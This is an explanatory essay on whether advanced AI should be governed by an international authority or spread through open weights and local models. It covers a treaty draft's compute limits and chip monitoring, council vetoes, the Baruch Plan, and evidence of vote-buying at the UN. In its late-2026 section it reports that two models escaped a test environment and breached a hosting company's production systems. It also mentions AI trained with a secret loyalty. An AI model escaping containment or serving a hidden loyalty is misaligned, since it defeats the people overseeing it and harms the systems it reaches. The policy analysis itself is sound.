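# A single international authority over AI, or AI in everyone's hands: corruption, trust and concentrated power

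## The two proposals and what divides them

An international AI authority, which does not yet exist, would be a body set up by states with the power to inspect, license, forbid or itself carry out the most advanced AI development. Its advocates fear that competing companies and governments will build systems nobody can control, or that someone will use advanced AI to do enormous harm, and they doubt that any country can prevent this alone. Others want as many people as possible to have AI on machines they own. They expect a central body to end up serving whoever gains control of it, and they think that person or government would have more power than any earlier ruler.

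The two camps fear different people, and four terms help distinguish their fears. Corruption is the use of entrusted power for private gain. Capture is the steering of a public body towards the interests of those it should oversee, or of one powerful member, with or without bribery. Even a scrupulously honest agency can be captured if all its experts come from the companies it inspects and share the industry's outlook. Concentration of power means that few people can decide for many and few others can stop them. Lock-in is an arrangement of power that nobody, inside or outside it, can undo any longer.

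### What there is to control

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer produces them by training, in which computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the numbers a little at a time until the model does its task better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. The specialised chips used for training differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, units of one Nvidia H100 chip. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, would be AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

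Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, in buildings that use a lot of electricity and that inspectors can find, but the finished weights can be copied onto a disk. Plans for central control therefore tend to apply before or during training, and they depend on verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Once a developer has published a model for download, there is much less left to verify.

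### Inspecting, forbidding and building

The phrase "international authority" covers three jobs. The first is inspection, which leaves development to companies and national programmes. An inspecting authority sets standards, sends auditors, perhaps issues licences, and can hold back a system that fails inspection. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

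An authority with the power to forbid would limit what anyone may build. The Decoder reported in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* (2025) that more than 1,000 experts and public figures called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that this was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, so the signatories may not agree on how much they were asking to forbid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation, has drafted a treaty.

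A building authority would develop the strongest AI itself through a joint project, a single programme that several states or companies run in place of their separate ones. The project would be modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together.

Many proposals combine these jobs. Before the first global summit on AI safety, in 2023, a group that included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio called for a treaty that would set worldwide limits on training compute and create both a compliance commission like the IAEA and a "CERN for AI safety" (PRWeb, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, 2023). That CERN would pool money and expertise for safety research. It would not need to train frontier models, so it would be much less powerful than the joint projects that others also compare to CERN.

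How much power the authority needs, and how much damage it could do in the wrong hands, depends on its job. An inspecting authority needs access and the right to refuse approval. If captured, it could approve its friends' projects and delay those of their rivals. A forbidding authority has to enforce its ban on everyone, including groups that never signed an agreement. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of the company OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. A building authority would hold the strongest AI in existence, so whoever captured the authority would also control that AI. They might not have to seize it openly, because a developer could train the AI to have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular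 person or group.

### Open weights, local running and distributed training

The phrase "decentralised AI" is just as loose. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Local AI runs on hardware its user controls rather than on a provider's servers, and it is also personal AI when it serves one person. Distributed training means training one model on computers in many places, connected by ordinary networks.

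Open weights, local running and distributed training can easily exist separately. A company can publish the weights of a model it trained in a single data centre, and most people may use that model on rented servers. A phone maker can put a model on a handset but keep the weights secret. Volunteers could train a model together across the internet and then keep its weights secret too. Open weights spread the power to alter a model, local running spreads the power to use one without asking a provider, and distributed training would spread the power to make one. Distributed training should worry inspectors most, because it might let people assemble a large training run without housing the chips in a conspicuous building.

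Attempts at control can also push people towards decentralisation. In *Import AI 351* (2023), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that if a law requires a licence to develop something, people will find a way to develop it untraceably. His example was Shoggoth Systems, an anonymous project for distributing software and AI models from peer to peer to avoid censorship. One small project is weak evidence that controls generally have this effect, but anyone who proposes a licence still has to explain what would happen to people who don't apply for one.

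Decisions about a model can also be shared while the model stays where it is. Under multi-signature control, several independent key holders must approve an action such as starting a training run or releasing a model.

### Companies and national governments

A small number of companies currently train the frontier models, and the governments of the countries where they work can give those companies orders. Power over AI therefore lies with neither a world body nor the public, though the two camps often argue as if only those two could hold it.

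An episode from October 2026 shows that the second of these powers can let one government decide whether another country's inspectors may examine a model. The US government had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing, and then lifted the block, as CNA reported in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic would give the US government more power. Long Yue (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a draft bill the company sent to members of Congress that would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

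According to Infobae (2026), Altman himself said on a podcast in July that it would be terrible if one company, person or model had more power than the rest of the world combined. He said this would end in long-term disaster even if it brought some short-term safety.

Weakening one centre of power can therefore strengthen another. If states refuse to create an authority, the companies and their home governments keep the power they have. A ban on open weights sends customers back to the providers of closed models. Merging the laboratories into a joint project ends the commercial race but leaves one organisation with everything the competitors had. Publishing weights takes customers and influence away from the closed providers, but also removes a point where a government could step in against misuse. Whoever can afford to train the next model still chooses whether to publish it.

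### The dispute in 2023

The 2023 text by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever is the usual starting point. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". This international authority would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable, and that companies could begin by adopting parts of it voluntarily, with individual countries following. They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a project for existing efforts to join, possibly creating an authority that builds AI itself, or everyone could agree to limit the yearly growth in frontier capability, a mild form of prohibition.

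OpenAI's leaders set limits on the idea that retellings often omit. The agency would deal with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects could work below the threshold without licences or audits. OpenAI's leaders wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but admitted that they did not yet know how to design it. This is a large gap, because an agency with the power to stop anyone needs a check on its own power.

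Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, identified this weakness in November 2023, though he was not answering the agency proposal in particular. In *My techno-optimism* he objected to plans for saving the world that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and trust them to use it wisely. His example was OpenAI, where a board of five had tried to dismiss Altman based on secret information and would not explain itself until employees threatened to quit. Later in the essay he briefly discussed a proposal for a multinational consortium to build advanced AI. He thought that if it succeeded in creating superintelligence, it could easily become a minimal world government in practice. He preferred technology that strengthens defence and avoids central control where possible.

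Buterin also ran nine online polls asking people to choose between two ways of restricting advanced AI, either giving a single entity a monopoly with a ten-year head start or making everyone wait ten years. The monopolist was a corporation, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Clark called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal", which seems about right. The samples were small, and people who answer such polls online are not a representative sample. A bigger problem is that respondents could not choose an agency that inspects many developers and builds nothing, so the results are evidence against an authority that builds AI but very little evidence about one that only inspects it. Buterin read them more broadly. He thought that licensing schemes meet resistance because people expect them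 to lead to a monopoly, and he wondered whether it would be more popular to ban the most advanced research and require everything still allowed to be open source.

That suggestion resembles OpenAI's. Both would restrict AI above some threshold and leave it free below, and both leave open where the threshold should be and who can move it. Buterin also doubted the opposite plan, a world of many rival AIs that keep one another in check. He suspected it would be unstable because the strongest AI might improve itself and pull ahead.

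### Where the parties stand in late 2026

Two events revived the dispute in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Fortune (2026) said the incident alarmed people inside and outside the laboratories. Washington was also discussing a ban on Chinese open-weight models. In a separate article, Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, came out against such a ban on 24 July and shared an open letter.

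*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) was coordinated by Microsoft, and its signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers, whereas open weights let many researchers look for flaws and give defenders tools to match those of attackers. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that use models, so they benefit commercially when models are cheap and plentiful, though their argument about points of failure may still be sound. But they are arguing against premature restrictions in American law, and they take no position on an international agency.

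Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July asking for "mandatory safety testing" and tighter controls on chips, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He also wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development*. In a further letter the next day, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. OpenAI as a company had signed the open-weights letter. The two positions are compatible as long as open models stay below whatever line the pacing applies to, but if they reach it, OpenAI will have to choose between them.

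According to Aguirre (2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration at the United Nations in September that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the next day. Aguirre was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. According to a commentary in IPS Journal (2026), the Finnish-Norwegian proposal calls for common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessment before release, independent evaluation, and an international institution to set standards and coordinate a response when AI systems cross dangerous capability thresholds. The writer wanted further measures, including compulsory risk registries and an emergency mechanism like the one the United States and China are reportedly working on. Aguirre asks every country to license AI companies, halt the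 most dangerous lines of development and bar firms that fail basic safety requirements from its market, none of which requires an international body.

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have meanwhile opened their own channel. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a line for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This arrangement is not an international authority, but such an authority would miss much of what it was meant to monitor if either country stayed out.

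On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. CNA reports that it would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. The signatories also want frontier models to start out physically cut off from outside networks. This would be a modest inspecting authority, which suits the evidence behind the proposal. The scientists described some of the summer's breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, but he also attributes the incidents to engineering failures. The two sides agree on much of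 the diagnosis but disagree about whether companies that failed at ordinary security will fix it without somebody checking. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the bloc's existing AI Act sufficient.

A few days later, the news site The Information reported that Altman had described to OpenAI's staff three ways the race might end. In one, an agency like the IAEA enforces safety standards. In another, which he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the main laboratories merge or pool their output in something like CERN and supply models to the participating countries. In the third, a single developer builds AI that improves itself, grows overwhelmingly rich and uses the money to "melt everyone else's GPUs", meaning to deprive its rivals of chips. Altman named this outcome after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Sam Altman outlines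 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), in The News International, quotes him as adding, "Obviously I think that one's terrible". He reportedly favours the agency, and OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to push for.

This account comes from people who spoke to The Information, two of them by Long's count, and it is a summary of a talk rather than a policy. Altman also told staff that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors, although both the agency and the merger need coordination that would require it to. For now, he gives up little by holding this preference. He also left out any outcome in which ordinary people have strong AI of their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang attack the regulatory plans from the side of wider access, saying that such rules would burden newer developers and amount to capture by the incumbents. Meanwhile, OpenAI,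 Google and Anthropic are preparing an industry standards body, which would begin work around the end of the year.

### Four questions for any arrangement

The labels "central" and "decentralised" are little help in judging which proposal is safer, since an agency with many checks on it may be safer than an open market with one supplier, and the reverse can also hold. Four plainer questions are more useful.

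- Who decides? Somebody's vote or signature starts a training run, permits a release or orders a stop. For a treaty body the answer may be all member states, a few powerful ones, or the technical staff whose reports nobody else can read. For an open-weight model it is the developer up to the day of release and every user afterwards.
- Who can check? People outside the circle that decides need some way to see what the systems and their owners do. The British institute had the expertise to test American models and could still lose its early access by a decision in Washington.
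- Who can leave? A customer who can move to another provider, or run a model at home, has a hold over the provider. A state that can walk out of a treaty has a similar hold over the authority, but there the exit may also wreck the protection that everyone else joined for.
- What can be undone? Members can in principle amend or dissolve an agency, unless it has grown strong enough to prevent them. Nobody can recall published weights, however badly the release turns out.

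## How an international authority would set limits and check them

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed plan so far for an authority with the power to forbid AI development. Its fifteen articles, each with a commentary, specify fairly exactly who would make decisions, who could check compliance and who could leave. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that stops anyone from training much stronger general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign this soon, but they want a text ready in case governments come to want one. They also sketch a slower route that begins with information exchanges and secure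 lines of communication between Washington and Beijing.

### The limits on training

The limits apply to training compute because a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check the estimate. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run beforehand and wait for approval. Above 10^24, training is illegal unless the authority makes an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. A separate limit of 10^23 covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and many had open weights. The separate limit is meant to stop people from improving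 these models much.

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the agreement, counts about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. Companies could keep running those models, but nobody could lawfully train another at that scale.

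Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed the same ceiling of 10^24. He expected that states would have to lower it as algorithms improved, and he wanted them to meet at least once a year to review it. Other plans would raise the threshold instead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at which governments begin to examine a model closely, and which they intend to raise so that it covers only a few frontier systems. Regulators can raise the threshold if they only want to examine the leading models, but an authority that wants to keep a given capability out of everyone's reach has to lower its limit, and must supervise more people each time it does.

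For a training run in the middle range, the developer gives the authority the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. The authority's staff read the data under supervision and may not copy it. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing. During the run, the staff can ask for intermediate versions of the model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a Portuguese language model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from two foreign officials, and Brazil would have no vote in the body that governs them.

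### Finding the chips and watching them

The limits are hard to enforce unless someone knows where the computing happens. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

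The limit of 16 chips is based on how long a small cluster would need to break the rules. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. Sixteen chips would then perform 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format, which roughly doubles the chip's speed, and arrive at 7.3 days and two years. On either set of assumptions, an undeclared cluster at the limit could train a small model within weeks but would need years to train a forbidden one.

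Their figures for other sizes also explain the order in which governments would search:

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
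| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the deadline falls around or shortly before the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run. The timetable is sensible, but it conflicts with the treaty text. It allows states two years for their smallest clusters, while the treaty requires them to find and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 chips within 120 days.

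Large sites are easy to find. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its heat and transmission lines. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters, which draw similar amounts of power, to make sure nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre. They think intelligence services can probably locate sites down to about 10,000 chips. Finding smaller sites depends on sales records, interviews with the technicians who install cooling systems, informers and sting operations, and finding those with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters at the limit, and the wide range shows how inaccurate the first inventory would be.

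Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres would stay where they are, with monitors added. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely. Anyone moving AI chips would need approval and have to give 14 days' notice. The authority would treat a broken chip as working until it had certified the chip's destruction. New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. A factory the authority couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips.

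Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips are doing. With current methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables would make training very hard while still letting people use AI. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of declared work to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Tamper-resistant controls built into the chips might replace some inspections, but Scher and colleagues expect these to take another two to five years to develop.

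This scheme assumes that running existing models is fairly harmless. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through their own work. They warn that once a model can automate much of AI development, controlling training is no longer enough, and inspectors must also check what people use models for. Their judgement is now more than a year old, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 were already worried about automated AI development. An authority founded now might need more intrusive powers than the draft gives it, and the need grows with each year of delay.

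### The council and its vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the authority. Its first members, and perhaps its only ones, would be the United States and China. The council would set policy, adopt the budget (which its members would fund), approve surprise inspections and appoint the Director-General, who would run the technical staff for a four-year term, renewable once. It could act only if all its members agreed, and each member could veto staff decisions. Other states could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them, and its own amendments would take effect for all states as soon as its members agreed.

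The Director-General can act without the council only if delay would be a security risk. He or she can then immediately change the compute thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Scher and colleagues think the need for consensus will protect the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. Consensus does keep the limits fixed, but if algorithms improve, fixed limits will allow stronger models every year. Either member could then weaken the agreement by refusing to tighten the limits.

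*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same compute thresholds and the same limit of 16 chips but places them under a very different governing body, an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the member states elect the other ten by region. Each council member has one vote and none has a veto, so a majority can order an inspection. A conference of all member states, also with one vote each, decides overall policy and the budget. Developers in the middle range report their plans and may start if the agency hasn't answered within 30 days, though it can extend that period.

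The notes to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies acknowledge that this version, being more centralised, needs more trust, and that states might doubt the agency could stay independent of its most powerful members. The two-member council avoids this problem by giving those members formal control. It is probably easier to negotiate, since the two governments that matter most give up the least, but other countries would live under rules that those two could change without them.

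### Inspections and force

Suppose the United States suspects that China has hidden a cluster and asks for a challenge inspection. The council has to approve the request by consensus, so China could block it, just as the United States could block a Chinese request to inspect a site in Texas. If China consents, it has to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

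The authority therefore relies heavily on the two powers' own intelligence services. Each power runs its own verification effort, and the technical staff must pass everything they learn to both powers unfiltered. Member states may not interfere with one another's satellites or hide things from them. They also offer asylum to people who report hidden chips or forbidden training, which may be the best way to learn about a project inside a military base. Refusing an inspection would itself strongly suggest that a state was hiding something.

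A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The council can then require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that never signed, may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

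The council reviews an attack only after it happens. Since it decides by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they believe the present race creates greater ones.

A state may leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that time it must surrender or disable its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and the other members may still attack it later if it tries to build superintelligence. For most countries, leaving would therefore mean giving up serious AI hardware. It's hard to see how anyone could enforce this on the United States or China without a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such terms are hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear non-proliferation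 treaty and built its bomb despite UN sanctions.

### Why the authority's reach tends to grow

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used earlier research that put the fall at about tenfold every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. The estimates are close, but both are averages over the past, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

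If the computing power needed for a given job falls threefold a year, a job that takes 16 chips today will take about five next year, fewer than two the year after, and only one after roughly two and a half years. If it falls sixfold a year, one chip will be enough after about a year and a half. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A home computer could therefore do the work of today's 16-chip cluster after about three and a half to four and a half years at the slower rate, or two to three years at the faster rate.

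The compute thresholds become less effective in the same way. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, one that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone could then train a model the authority had meant to prohibit, without having to report it.

The authority could respond by lowering its limits, which the draft allows. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible next step for clusters. But with repeated cuts, the limits would eventually cover single chips and then home computers. The researchers doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable even if it worked. So they propose stopping the progress that makes the cuts necessary.

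For this reason, the authority would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, and distributed training that would work outside monitored facilities. It would monitor some of this research, classed as "controlled", and ban the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications such as drug discovery would remain legal. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they take no pleasure in proposing it.

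The ban leaves home computers alone and relies on monitoring researchers instead. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted topics, keep track of where they work now and place auditors in organisations that look risky. The number of people involved depends on how broadly the authority applies this monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. An authority could plausibly keep in touch with 5,000 people. But, as Scher and colleagues admit, a handful of researchers using ordinary computers to work on an entirely different approach to AI might escape notice.

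A partly successful ban would not gain much time. If it cut the yearly improvement in efficiency from threefold to about 1.7-fold (half the pace on a logarithmic scale), one chip would match today's 16 after five years instead of two and a half. For the 16-chip limit to hold for 20 years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 15 per cent a year. Most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law, so a ban on funding and publication would probably slow the field a great deal, but nobody knows whether it would slow it to 15 per cent. If it didn't, the authority would have to watch more researchers or computers, or accept that it was losing control.

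An open-ended prohibition therefore pressures the authority to expand even if everyone who runs it is honest. Supporters can reply that the pressure comes from the technology and would exist under any arrangement meant to prevent superintelligence. That seems right, but it is also a reason to decide in advance which powers the authority may never acquire. The draft leaves home computers alone, but that is a judgment a later council could reverse by amendment.

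### What an agency needs and what a joint project needs

An agency that only inspects needs much less. In Belfield's plan, national regulators supervise the companies in their own countries, and an International AI Agency harmonises and monitors the national systems. It can concentrate on five to ten very large companies, because nobody else can afford a frontier training run. Countries without a certified regulatory system would lose the right to import advanced chips.

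Auditors could do some of the checking without seeing anyone's secrets. In one method Belfield describes, they send a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer is late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the computation itself. The agency needs skilled staff, access to data centres and states willing to withhold chips, but not a list of permitted algorithms or a register of researchers. It holds no strong AI of its own.

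Much of the agency's strength would come from the countries that host the chip industry. Belfield says that the controlled items in the nuclear trade each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. This concentration makes a threat to cut off chips more credible than most international sanctions, but it would also let a few exporting governments choose whether to enforce the agency's findings or ignore them. The plan also works only as long as frontier training needs enormous numbers of chips, and Belfield acknowledges that big improvements in algorithms or distributed training would make it much less compelling.

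A CERN-style laboratory that only does safety research, like the one Bengio and others called for in 2023, would need money and access to companies' models, but no authority over anyone. Ho and colleagues describe a similar AI Safety Project and foresee fairly modest problems: companies may not let it see their best models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies' own laboratories, where they are most useful.

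Belfield's joint project is much bigger. The United States, its allies and the companies would begin with a pilot, invest more if it went well, merge the remaining projects into it, and then seek agreements with adversaries. He estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 200,000 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars. The project would have to protect its model weights from foreign intelligence services. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company had security good enough to reliably stop a criminal syndicate. The project's members would also have to agree on who may use the results.

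Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a giant project run by one company or one state. This is plausible if the partners can watch and restrain one another. But CERN never had to stop anyone else from building a particle accelerator, whereas a joint AI project must prevent others from training comparable models if it is to end the race. Otherwise it is just another competitor. It therefore needs inspectors, chip controls and probably the research ban as well, and it also owns the strongest AI.

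A ban on superintelligence could also lead to a joint project to build it. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose, so governments that set up an authority to enforce the ban might later ask it to oversee that project.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed an authority with all these powers. In June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. States would surrender the technology to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials for nuclear fission and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the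 controls were working.

Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation. Each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members could veto any action it proposed to take, so a great power caught diverting uranium could have protected itself. The agreement would then have bound only the weaker states, and no country would have given up its bombs for a promise that its main rival could break without penalty.

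The same provision looked like a trap to Moscow. The United States and its friends had a comfortable majority in the United Nations, and the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection against being outvoted. Baruch's plan would have required it to open its territory and give up control of its uranium to a body where the majority sided with Washington, while the Americans kept their bombs until the last stage. The Soviet government proposed instead that states ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls later, and it refused to give up the veto. The commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no practical effect without Soviet consent.

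In the studies that Hatz reviews, historians and policy researchers blame not only the voting rule but also the growing hostility of the early Cold War, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. They think the non-proliferation treaty of 1970, by contrast, became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this view, a fairer constitution in 1946 might have changed little, and an AI treaty may have to wait until the United States and China share a similar fear.

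One 2025 draft proposes a two-member council of the United States and China. Nobody could outvote China, which answers the Soviet objection, but either country could block an inspection of its own sites, the kind of self-protection Baruch wanted to rule out. Another 2025 draft proposes a 15-member council with no veto, as Baruch wanted, so China would have to accept that eight other governments could vote to send inspectors onto its territory.

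## How international bodies are bought, pressured and captured

No AI authority exists yet, so evidence on how one might go wrong must come from older bodies. The 15-member council in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft copies the make-up of the UN Security Council but not its veto. Economists have estimated what a temporary seat on the Security Council is worth to the country that holds it.

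### Buying votes

Temporary members of the Security Council serve for two years and cannot stand again straight away. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, examined whether developing countries receive more foreign aid while they hold a seat. Comparing members with non-members would prove little, because regional powers such as Brazil win seats more often than Laos does and may attract different amounts of aid anyway. Kuziemko and Werker therefore compared each country with itself in other years, using US aid figures from 1946 to 2001. Without the extra controls, their equation is:

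ln(aid) = β × member + country effect + year effect + regional trend + error

"Member" is 1 in the years when a country sits on the Council and 0 otherwise. The country effect controls for any lasting reasons donors favour that country, and the year effect controls for changes in the overall aid budget. β is the change in aid associated with holding a seat.

The estimate of β is 0.466, which means 59 per cent more US aid (e^0.466 is about 1.59). This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.239 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly zero to about 155 per cent. Aid from UN agencies rose by 8 per cent, which could easily be chance.

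The differences between years are more persuasive. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years into three groups by how many New York Times articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Countries start campaigning for a seat years ahead and can't know which crises will occur during their term, so whether a country serves in a busy year or a quiet one is largely luck.

| Press coverage of the Council | Change in US aid to members | Change in UN aid to members |
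|---|---|---|
| Least | −8% | −10% |
| Middle | +54% | −6% |
| Most | +169% | +53% |

Only the two figures for the busiest years are statistically significant. In those years a typical member could expect an extra $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN. Kuziemko and Werker lost over a quarter of their data when they also controlled for income per head. With that control, the busy-year increase in US aid fell to about 110 per cent and the evidence for it was weaker.

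The timing also suggests payment for votes. Aid rises in the year a country wins election, reaches about twice its usual level in the second year of the term, and then drops back. If donors were giving more because they had just learned how poor the country was, aid would probably stay high after the term ended. Most of the extra UN money came through UNICEF, the children's agency, whose directors had all been American since 1947.

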